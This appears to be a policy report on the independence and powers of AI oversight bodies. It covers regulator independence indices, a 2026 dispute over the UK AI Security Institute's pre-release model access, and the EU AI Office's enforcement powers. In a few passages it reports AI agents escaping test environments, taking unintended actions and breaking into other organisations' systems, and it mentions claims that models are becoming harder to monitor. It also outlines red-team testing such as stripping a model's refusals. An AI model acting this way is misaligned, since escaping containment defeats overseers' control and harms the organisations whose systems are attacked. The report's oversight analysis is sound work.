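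The GDPR's minimum no longer binds Britain, but Britain must satisfy the EU if European companies are to keep sending it personal data freely. In the EDPB's *Opinion 26/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025), Europe's data protection authorities asked the Commission to examine the new appointment and dismissal rules more closely, and noted that ministers had gained powers to change parts of the regulator's governance by secondary legislation. Open Rights Group (2026), a British campaign group, argued that the act gives the government more scope to interfere with an already compromised regulator. The Commission renewed its approval in December 2025, before Britain had appointed the board. No comparable outside check exists for the independence of AI authorities.

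The new regulator started work without a permanent chair. On 26 November the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, launched an inquiry into the regulator's culture, accountability and governance, and its relationship with her department. DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) describes the inquiry as a response to Edwards's departure. Karon Monaghan, a barrister, leads it, and the department consulted the regulator's board on the inquiry's terms. The inquiry is far less intrusive than the Austrian Chancellor's unlimited right to information, but Monaghan will have to judge the regulator's relationship with the minister who commissioned her work.

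## How is a regulator's independence measured, and does the law make a difference?

In its rulings, the CJEU decides whether an authority is independent enough. Political scientists have instead tried to score how much independence the law gives a regulator, to compare many regulators and test whether the law makes a difference in practice. Much of this research builds on an index from *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002), which adapted it from earlier work on central banks.

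### Gilardi's index

The index consists of 21 questions about the rules that govern a regulator, in five groups:

- Agency head (six questions): how long the term is, who makes the appointment, who can dismiss the head and why, whether the head may hold another government post or serve again, and whether the law requires the appointee to be independent.
- Board (six questions): the same questions about its members.
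- Government and parliament (four questions): whether the law calls the agency independent, what it owes the government and parliament in reports, and who besides a court can overturn its decisions.
- Finances and organisation (four questions): where the money comes from, and who controls the budget, the internal structure and personnel policy.
- Regulatory powers (one question): whether the agency regulates alone, shares the job or only gives advice.

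Each answer has a fixed score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means more independence. A term of more than eight years scores 1.00, a five-year term 0.60, and no fixed term 0.00. The score for dismissal is 1.00 if nobody can dismiss the head, 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law doesn't mention dismissal, and 0.00 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will.

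Gilardi averages the answers within each group and then averages the five results, so the single question about powers weighs as much as all six about the agency's head. He admits that any way of combining the groups is arbitrary and says this one is the simplest. Belgium's energy regulator scored 0.75, France's food safety agency 0.37, and German electricity regulation, which a ministry then handled itself, 0.00.

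Gilardi built the index to find out why governments give power to independent regulators. One theory is that they need to reassure investors. A company will hesitate to enter a newly opened electricity market if ministers can later change the rules to favour the old state monopoly. The scores fit this theory fairly well, since regulators of energy, telecoms and finance were more independent than those for food and medicines. AI oversight has more in common with food safety, so a government that wants AI companies to invest may see little reason to make their regulator independent.

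### Weights from data

In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop object to the equal weights. They also object to counting an agency's powers as part of its independence, because an agency can use narrow powers freely or wide powers on a minister's orders.

Hanretty and Koop take their alternative from educational testing, treating agencies as students and legal provisions as exam questions. An exam question reveals ability only to the extent that strong students do better on it than weak students. In the model, an agency's tendency to have a strong provision is x* = α + βθ + error, where θ is the agency's overall formal independence, α reflects how easily agencies get the provision, and β measures how closely the provision goes together with overall independence. Provisions with a high β count for more.

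The model was estimated from a survey of 175 agencies worldwide. Four of Gilardi's questions were dropped because their β was negative or close to zero: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to parliament, and whether it regulates alone. The length of board members' terms was the most informative item.

The model can identify which provisions tend to occur together, but not which ones matter. For example, the rule on who appoints the head may be unrelated to the rest of a statute and still determine who runs the regulator, and Hanretty and Koop accept that it may affect independence in practice. The two sets of scores are highly correlated, so the choice of index makes little difference for most purposes.

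### Three bodies scored

The table applies a short version of Gilardi's index to three bodies from earlier sections. The scores are the author's illustration, not published ratings. The short version leaves out the questions about the board, because the British AI Security Institute has no governing board, and the question about overturning decisions, because the institute issues no binding decisions.

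| Item | AI Security Institute | AESIA (Spain) | Information Commission (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head: length of term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Head: dismissal | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| *Average for the head* | *0.17* | *0.00* | *0.44* |
| Law states independence | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Source of budget | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Personnel policy | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *Average for finances and organisation* | *0.00* | *0.25* | *0.75* |
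| Regulatory powers | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Overall score** | **0.04** | **0.50** | **0.80** |

The overall score is the average of the two group averages and the two single items. For AESIA it is (0.00 + 1.00 + 0.25 + 0.75) / 4 = 0.50. For the Information Commission it is (0.44 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.80, and for the institute it is 0.17 / 4 = 0.04.

The institute scores close to zero because it sits inside a ministry and only advises. Its only positive score, oddly, is for an item on which it has no legal provision. No law covers the dismissal of its director, and the index assigns 0.33 in such cases. AESIA scores 0.00 on the same item because its president is a secretary of state, whom the government can dismiss at will.

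Several scores depend on judgement. AESIA scores 1.00 for stated independence because it is described as "autonomous". A stricter coder would give it 0.00, halving its overall score to 0.25. Its 0.75 for powers depends on Spain dividing AI oversight as proposed in the bill that was pending in June 2026. British law allows the Information Commission's chair a term of up to seven years but sets no minimum. In the table, this counts as a term at the appointer's discretion and scores 0.20. Scoring it as a seven-year term would give 0.80 and raise the Commission's overall score to 0.87.

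Leaving out the board also raises the Information Commission's score. A minister appoints its non-executive members (0.00) for three-year terms (0.20), so a board group with these two items would average 0.10. Adding it as a fifth group lowers the overall score from 0.80 to 0.66. Removing powers from the four-group version instead, following Hanretty and Koop, gives the Information Commission 0.73 and AESIA 0.42. The three bodies rank in the same order each time, but small differences between scores mean little.

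### Does independence on paper carry over into practice?

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 West European regulators, including financial, competition and telecoms authorities. The study measured independence in practice by looking at regulators' relations with both politicians and industry. Gilardi and Maggetti list its indicators, which include how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency meets with either group, who influences its budget, and whether appointments are partisan.

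Maggetti tested whether formal independence was necessary or sufficient for independence in practice, and found that it was neither. The test used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores each agency from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to the group of independent agencies. A condition counts as necessary if it is nearly always present when independence is high, and as sufficient if it nearly always leads to high independence. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was more independent of politicians in practice than on paper, while the reverse was true of the Dutch telecoms authority. Older agencies and agencies in countries where several parties or institutions must agree to a change tended to be more independent. Agencies that took an active part in European networks of regulators were more independent of industry.

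This is weak evidence that the law makes no difference. A simple regression on the 16 agencies gives a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with both no effect and a strong one. All 16 also had a fair amount of formal independence, so the comparison provides little evidence about bodies with almost none, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* used a larger sample and a cruder measure. The sample covers the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 West European countries. The measure combines how quickly an agency's heads turn over with how often a new head arrives within six months of a change of government. They assume that politicians who control an agency replace its head with someone they prefer. After Greece's 2004 election, for instance, the new government replaced the entire board of the financial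 markets regulator.

After accounting for differences between countries, Hanretty and Koop found that the heads of agencies with more formal independence stayed in office longer and more often kept their posts through changes of government. The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence, roughly a typical difference between agencies, raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The general strength of the rule of law had more than twice the effect. Greece would have needed both Norway's rule of law and nearly the strongest statute in the sample to make its regulator as independent as Germany's BaFin.

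The result is also somewhat fragile. Without the controls, formal and actual independence were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.03), possibly because countries where politicians interfere more also write stronger guarantees. Italian regulators, for example, score high on formal independence and German ones low. When Hanretty and Koop counted new heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant. The measure also cannot distinguish an independent head from an obedient one, since both may stay for years, and it does not capture industry influence.

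A later study suggests that legal protection can lead to more partisan appointments. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, traced the party ties of about 700 people appointed to lead more than 100 agencies in 16 West European countries. In the fifth of the sample with the least formal independence, 14% had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the fifth with the most. The link remained after controls for country, agency size and other factors. Ennser-Jedenastik attributes this to politicians trying to put allies in charge of agencies they can no longer give orders to.

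Party ties don't prove that an appointee obeys the party, and the study could count only public ties. Still, its result is compatible with Hanretty and Koop's. The holder of a protected post is harder to remove, so a government gains more by filling it with the person it wants. Ennser-Jedenastik also cites earlier findings that strong legal protection helps agency heads with ties to the opposition keep their jobs. The law therefore seems to do more to protect regulators in office than to keep the choice of new ones independent. The first appointments to a new AI regulator are especially important, because protection from removal would also protect a minister's loyalists.

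Independence does not guarantee good regulation either. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent on paper and in practice but drew wide criticism for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) compared national competition agencies and found that their formal independence had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation. However, these are very indirect measures of a competition agency's work, since both depend on many other things.

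### Data protection and AI bodies

Researchers have mostly studied the legal position of data protection authorities, although these authorities would be the obvious place to test the law's effect on AI oversight. *Comparing formal independence of data protection authorities in selected EU member states* (Schütz, 2012) drew on research on regulatory agencies to compare authorities in four countries. *Data Protection Authorities under the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Schütz, 2022) still found that the academic debate usually neglected their independence in practice.

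Within the EU, an index of formal independence can now explain less about how these authorities differ, because the GDPR gives them all many of the same rules. If two authorities have similar formal scores but one is much bolder, the difference probably comes from something else, such as funding or leadership.

AI oversight bodies are too new for a similar test. Hanretty and Koop's measure needs several changes of government and of agency head, and most AI safety institutes are less than three years old. With so few cases, a coincidence could easily distort the result. The British institute advertised for two new leaders in mid-2026, around the time Andy Burnham became prime minister. If the new leaders took office within six months of Burnham, the measure would record the departures as political replacements, whatever the reason for the vacancies.

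### What the indices miss at a testing institute

Gilardi's index measures independence from politicians, and its budget item can give a high score to an agency that depends on industry. An agency scores 1.00 on that item if all its money comes from outside government and 0.00 if taxpayers fund it. An AI safety institute funded entirely by developers would therefore get the top score for its budget.

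A testing institute also needs access to models, which the 21 questions do not cover. AI safety institutes currently get this access only with developers' consent.

An AI oversight body also needs people who understand advanced models, many of whom work for developers or could soon do so. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Gilardi and Maggetti's indicators of practice include moves between agency and industry, but the formal index has no question about rules that restrict them. An OECD survey found that over half of the regulators surveyed placed no restrictions on the jobs that professional staff could hold before or after working there.

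Finally, an institute needs computing power. If it runs its tests on a developer's machines, or on cloud credits from a company it evaluates, it depends on that company for its daily work and may reveal its methods to the company. The British institute is well placed because it has priority access to public computers.

These three dependencies (access, computing power and staff) could form a sixth group in the index. For access, a legal right to test could score 1.00, a binding contract 0.50 and goodwill 0.00. The British institute would score 0.00 for access and close to 1.00 for computing power. Its score for staff would depend on the rules about which jobs they can take after leaving.

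A testing institute without a right of access to models is less independent, because it may lose access to the next model if it publishes a harsh report on the current one. Hanretty and Koop would probably object that such a right is a power and does not belong in a measure of independence. That distinction is sound for most regulators. A telecoms authority with few powers, for example, can still criticise an operator freely, because it will not need the operator's consent to do so again.

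## What happens when developers share models voluntarily?

Britain's AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. It had worked this way for almost three years when, in September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with the institute. No British law required the companies to share them, although ministers had been promising one since 2024.

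### How voluntary access works

Voluntary sharing goes back to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers accepted that governments should test their most advanced models before release. The commitment was not binding. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. The committee wanted the next government to name the companies that had refused.

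Naming a company that refuses testing is almost the only sanction in a voluntary system, and ministers have been reluctant to use it. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models being tested. A company that refuses can therefore expect ministers to keep quiet, which may be part of what it takes to get the others to cooperate.

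In a typical test, the developer gives the institute's researchers remote access to a nearly finished model days or weeks before launch. They measure, for example, how much the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a network, and they try to get past its safeguards. Then they report to the developer, which decides what to fix and when to release the model.

The public agreements behind these tests are mostly statements of intent. In a July 2025 memorandum that also discussed data centres and the use of AI in public services, the government and OpenAI promised to share more technical information through the institute. Google DeepMind went further that December and agreed to give the institute access to its proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research. Courts normally cannot enforce such memoranda. The terms of individual tests, such as how many days the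 institute gets and what it may publish, appear to be confidential.

Developers have sometimes shown the institute much more than the product they were about to sell. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models with some protections off, and the reasoning of the internal system that monitors for dangerous requests. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them by retraining the filters or changing the software.

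By October 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025). In March 2026 Narayan (2026) told Parliament that, before releasing their models, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had dealt with many of the weaknesses the institute found. The tests also give ministers information that they could not get from public sources in time. In May 2026, for instance, the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

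This is a good record for a body without powers, but the evidence comes from the government and the companies, both of which want the arrangement to look effective. The figures do not show how many weaknesses the developers left in place, or whether any developer ever postponed a launch because the institute was worried.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The American government had been increasing its control over new models for months. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a July CNBC story, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use the latest models. Developers had previously decided this themselves. A White House official denied that the government approved releases.

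Britain still had access shortly before the dispute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the previous week, before its public release.

Anthropic then announced Mythos 5.1, which it made available only to a set of American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not get the model. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

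Politico revealed the request two days later. According to the summary of its story in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make US systems secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. The officials were unnamed, but they came from both governments and gave compatible accounts, so there is little reason to doubt that the White House made the request.

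The stated reason has some logic, because whoever first gets a model that is good at finding security holes has a chance to repair their own systems before others can attack them. But Britain needs time for repairs too, and the institute's tests help provide it. The American official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", which is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6 Astra unless US agencies had already finished with that model.

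Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, but Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company had replied to Kelly by the time *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) was published. The request's effect on particular models is therefore less certain than the request itself.

| Model | Did the institute test it before release? | Evidence |
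|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Yes | Statement by the Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | No | The institute's director acknowledged it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Reportedly not | Press reports based on Politico's story; no confirmation from Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | Reportedly not | Press reports based on Politico's story; no confirmation from OpenAI |

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so that developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House. There is less evidence for the reversal than for the request. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relied on the Telegraph and included no response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in November, treat as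 fact that access returned after 17 days, apparently counting from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The institute had already missed Mythos 5.1 by the time of Politico's report, so the interruption was longer than that.

The reversal allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to. Two days after the Telegraph's story, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). By then the institute depended on both the companies' goodwill and their government's tolerance, and British ministers have even less control over the latter.

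### Could a British law have prevented it?

British law can govern what OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Britain, but not how these American companies develop models in California. For example, the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to foreign websites with many British users, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from them and fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Parliament could similarly forbid developers from offering an advanced model in Britain until the institute has had, say, three weeks to test it.

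Such a law would have covered Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna if the companies offered them to British customers, but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. Parliament could close this gap by requiring any developer that does business in Britain to submit all its advanced models. But Britain would then be demanding that an American company give a foreign government a model that has hacking abilities and is not sold in Britain. The White House would probably object to this much more strongly than to voluntary sharing.

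A legal duty would still have strengthened the companies' position. The White House reportedly made a request, not an order, and a company can decline a request by citing a law it has to obey. But the American government could have replaced the request with an order. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Under such an order, the companies could have obeyed both governments only by keeping the new models off the British market. That would have protected British customers from untested models, but the institute still couldn't have tested them.

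Enforcement is another problem. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring its demands for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and many British customers, so they would have more to lose than 4chan from defying a British regulator, but they would have far more to lose from a quarrel with the American government.

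British law is easiest to enforce against Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company. Google DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3, and press reports of the White House's request did not mention the company. A British statute would therefore have been strongest against the developer that had caused the fewest problems. In September 2026, such a law might have secured some of the missing tests or delayed a few British launches, but only an agreement with the American government could have removed the cause of the dispute.

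### Two years of promised legislation

In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in that July's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, but did not list a bill for it. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said legislation would come within a year. It would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers.

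Members of the House of Lords were already discussing what the law should contain. In a debate that month, one peer recalled that a Lords committee had asked for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). The peer also warned ministers against rules that would shut out small companies or limit open-source development.

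The bill never appeared. By mid-2025 Kyle was talking about a broader bill in the next parliamentary session that would also cover copyright, and that September Kyle moved to another department. When an MP asked in October 2025 about making pre-release tests compulsory, Narayan described the institute's voluntary work. In April 2026 Narayan (2026) told Parliament that regulators should oversee nearly all AI at the point of use, which leaves most of the work to existing regulators in fields such as medicine and finance. This approach is reasonable for software that reads X-rays, but it does less about a general-purpose model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use.

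Ministers could have made the institute an executive agency without an act of Parliament, so lack of parliamentary time doesn't fully explain why it never became an arm's-length body. They decided instead to move it to the Cabinet Office.

Pressure for a law grew after AI agents broke out of their test environments that summer. On 4 September, the chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan reported to Parliament on the incidents and listed new spending and guidance on cyber security, but proposed no power to demand access to models (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

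The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, then called for an AI law and a new oversight body (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). The committee's 20 recommendations would require developers, as well as the organisations that use their systems, to check for harm in advance (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

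### The Commons committee and the prime minister

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute sees new models before release or hears about incidents, and does not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Another gap is the lack of any power to restrict or halt a release.

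The committee credits voluntary cooperation and skilled staff for the institute's "invaluable work" and wants to protect and strengthen both. It also stresses that the institute is not a regulator, and that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. These positions are easiest to reconcile if another body enforces the rules. If the institute itself had the power to halt releases, its relations with developers would change completely.

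Besides legislation, the committee proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It concedes that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

When the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered questions from committee chairs on 30 November, he quoted a letter in which the institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records four principles that Burnham wants countries to agree on. One is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps by working inside the companies. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, asked whether the developers would go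 along with this. Burnham replied that some of them had themselves said that intervention was needed.

So far the government has asked developers to cooperate and has not said it will force them to. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same day, announced a cabinet committee on AI chaired by Burnham and an effort to reach an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In it, the government asked AI companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The only bill it named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly covers essential services, data centres and IT providers. An amendment could add duties for AI developers, but the amendment the government announced that day concerned a review of whether the bill should cover government services.

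Narayan (2026) defended the emphasis on expertise with a historical example in a speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Narayan recalled that early laws against child labour achieved little until Britain created a factory inspectorate in 1833, because the state had no means of enforcing them. The example supports the institute's critics at least as well, because the first four inspectors had the legal right to enter a working mill and question people under oath. The AI Security Institute has many more experts, but it has to ask developers for access to their models.

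### What compulsory testing would add

A legal right of access would let the institute plan its work. At present, a developer in a hurry can offer it a few days with a model, or an earlier version, and the institute has to choose between a limited test and none. A legal right would also be fairer to the developers that cooperate. They now spend staff time on the tests and risk an embarrassing result, while a rival can avoid both by not taking part.

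A legal right of access would not be enough if nobody had to act on the test results. Suppose the institute finds on a Thursday that a model due for release on Monday will write working attack software for anyone who phrases the request as a school exercise, but the developer considers the risk acceptable because similar tools are already on the internet. Today the institute can tell ministers, and a minister can telephone the company. A right of access alone would not give anyone the power to delay the release. The law would also have to specify who can postpone it, on what evidence, and how quickly the company can appeal.

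The first argument against making the institute a regulator is that developers might be less open with it. OpenAI's engineers gave the testers unfinished safeguards and unprotected versions of models, which few statutes would have listed in advance. If the same testers could fine OpenAI, its lawyers would want to read every document first and might advise handing over only what the law required. Narayan made a similar point in an answer of March 2026, crediting close collaboration with industry for the sharing of information about risks.

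An institute that relies on voluntary access can also move faster, because it can start testing a new kind of model as soon as the developer agrees. To create a legal duty to share models, Parliament would have to define which models it covers, perhaps by the computing power used to train them, and developers might make that definition obsolete within a couple of years. A regulator also has to give notice of its decisions, hear objections and defend itself in court.

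The recruitment argument seems weaker. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute attracts technical talent although it pays less than private companies. People who want to do research might not want to draft enforcement notices. But access to unreleased models is probably part of the job's appeal, and a law that guaranteed it would help the institute recruit. Researchers might well leave if disputes like the one in September 2026 became common and left them with no new models to work on.

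### Separating the tester from the regulator

It is easier to compel people to cooperate and still have them speak candidly than the debate about the institute suggests. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can enter premises, seize wreckage and require witnesses to answer questions. Its task is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the law restricts the release of sensitive material such as cockpit recordings. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, licenses airlines and can ground them. Although pilots must answer the investigators' questions, they have reason to speak openly because there are limits on what the investigators may do with the answers.

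Britain could divide AI oversight in a similar way. A regulator would have the power to demand models, order delays and impose fines. The institute would continue to test models, usually arranging access with developers as it does now. If a developer refused or offered too little time, the regulator could order it to submit the model to the institute. This power would give developers a reason to agree on reasonable terms beforehand, so the regulator might seldom need to use it.

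The difficult part is deciding what the institute may tell the regulator. If it passes on everything, developers will treat its researchers as the regulator's staff, and separating the two bodies will achieve little. But the regulator might approve a model the institute knows to be dangerous if the institute tells it nothing. A workable rule might require the institute to report its final results and any serious danger, while keeping conversations with engineers and material about unfinished safeguards confidential. Some developers would still hold things back, because a final result can delay a release.

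Two bodies also need more experts than one, and few are available, judging by the small size of the European AI Office's evaluation unit. A British regulator could stay small by relying on the institute's tests, but it would need some specialists of its own to judge whether those tests were good. Otherwise the institute would in effect make the regulator's decisions without being accountable for them.

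The institute's accountability to Parliament has already drawn a complaint. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that MPs had waited almost two months for a reply to their request to meet the institute, and had then been given a date when Parliament was not sitting. An act could require the institute to report to Parliament every year, even if it gave the institute no power over developers.

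Another reason not to make the institute the regulator is that one of the incidents in the summer of 2026 happened in its own tests. An AI agent with internet access took actions that the testers had not intended. The institute stopped the work, investigated itself, published the results and began to tighten its controls. If it had also been the regulator, it would have had to judge OpenAI and Anthropic for containment failures while explaining one of its own. A separate regulator could inspect the institute's test environments as well as the companies'.

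## Which bodies can compel developers to hand over information?

Britain's AI Security Institute has to ask developers for access to their models, but the EU's AI Office can demand it. Since 2 August 2026 the office, part of the European Commission, has been able to require documents, inspect a model from the inside and seek fines against companies that refuse. No other AI oversight body has powers this broad. South Korea's science ministry can inspect a developer's premises but can impose only very small fines, and two American states rely on developers to report on themselves. Data protection authorities can demand almost any information that concerns personal data.

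### The AI Office's powers, step by step

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. In the meantime the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office still tries these talks first and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

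The mildest formal power is to request documents and information. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask developers for the technical documentation the act requires them to keep, and for any other information it needs to assess their compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

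If the documents are not enough, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. *Article 92* provides for access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

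Evaluators with only API access can see only how the finished product responds. Access to the weights also lets them remove a model's trained refusals and measure what it could do for someone who had stolen it.

The third power is to request corrective measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

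In urgent cases, the July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market after a preliminary finding of infringement. The act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. A developer could therefore argue in court that the Commission had given itself a power that Parliament and the member states had not granted.

### A fine for a company with €20 billion in sales

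All of these powers depend on fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps them at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a corrective measure.

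A developer that refuses to let the AI Office evaluate a model could be fined up to 3% of its previous year's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about eleven days' sales. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, that maximum would be 15% of turnover.

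The actual fine would probably be lower, because the Commission has to consider how serious the refusal was and how long it lasted. Before imposing a fine, it would send Tarn its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. Tarn could then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The maximum fine for hiding a document is the same as for the offence the document would reveal, so Tarn could not count on a smaller fine by refusing to hand it over. Refusing might still gain Tarn time, because it is doubtful that the Commission could charge it for each day of delay. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only a power to impose fines.

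### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers in the EU, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a false answer. The AI Act makes no such distinction. But according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request if the first goes unanswered, and a company that ignores both risks a fine.

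Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. In May, Christoph had asked whether the office would send routine requests to many companies or wait for something to go wrong. Its first round was fairly broad, but it came after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

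The Commission's tone sharpened over the next few weeks. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received demands for information about the attacks.

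Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found these insufficient and then sent its formal requests. This is the clearest sign so far that the statute makes a difference, because a body without powers would have had to accept what the companies offered. It is not yet known whether the compulsory answers were any better.

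In November the Commission sent both companies more questions. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had not announced any evaluation, corrective measure or fine, so developers do not yet know how it would react to an outright refusal.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's science minister can investigate when there is a complaint or a suspected breach of the AI Basic Act's rules on transparency, safety or high-impact AI. The minister can demand documents and send officials into a company's offices to examine its records, and can then order the company to stop or correct the breach.

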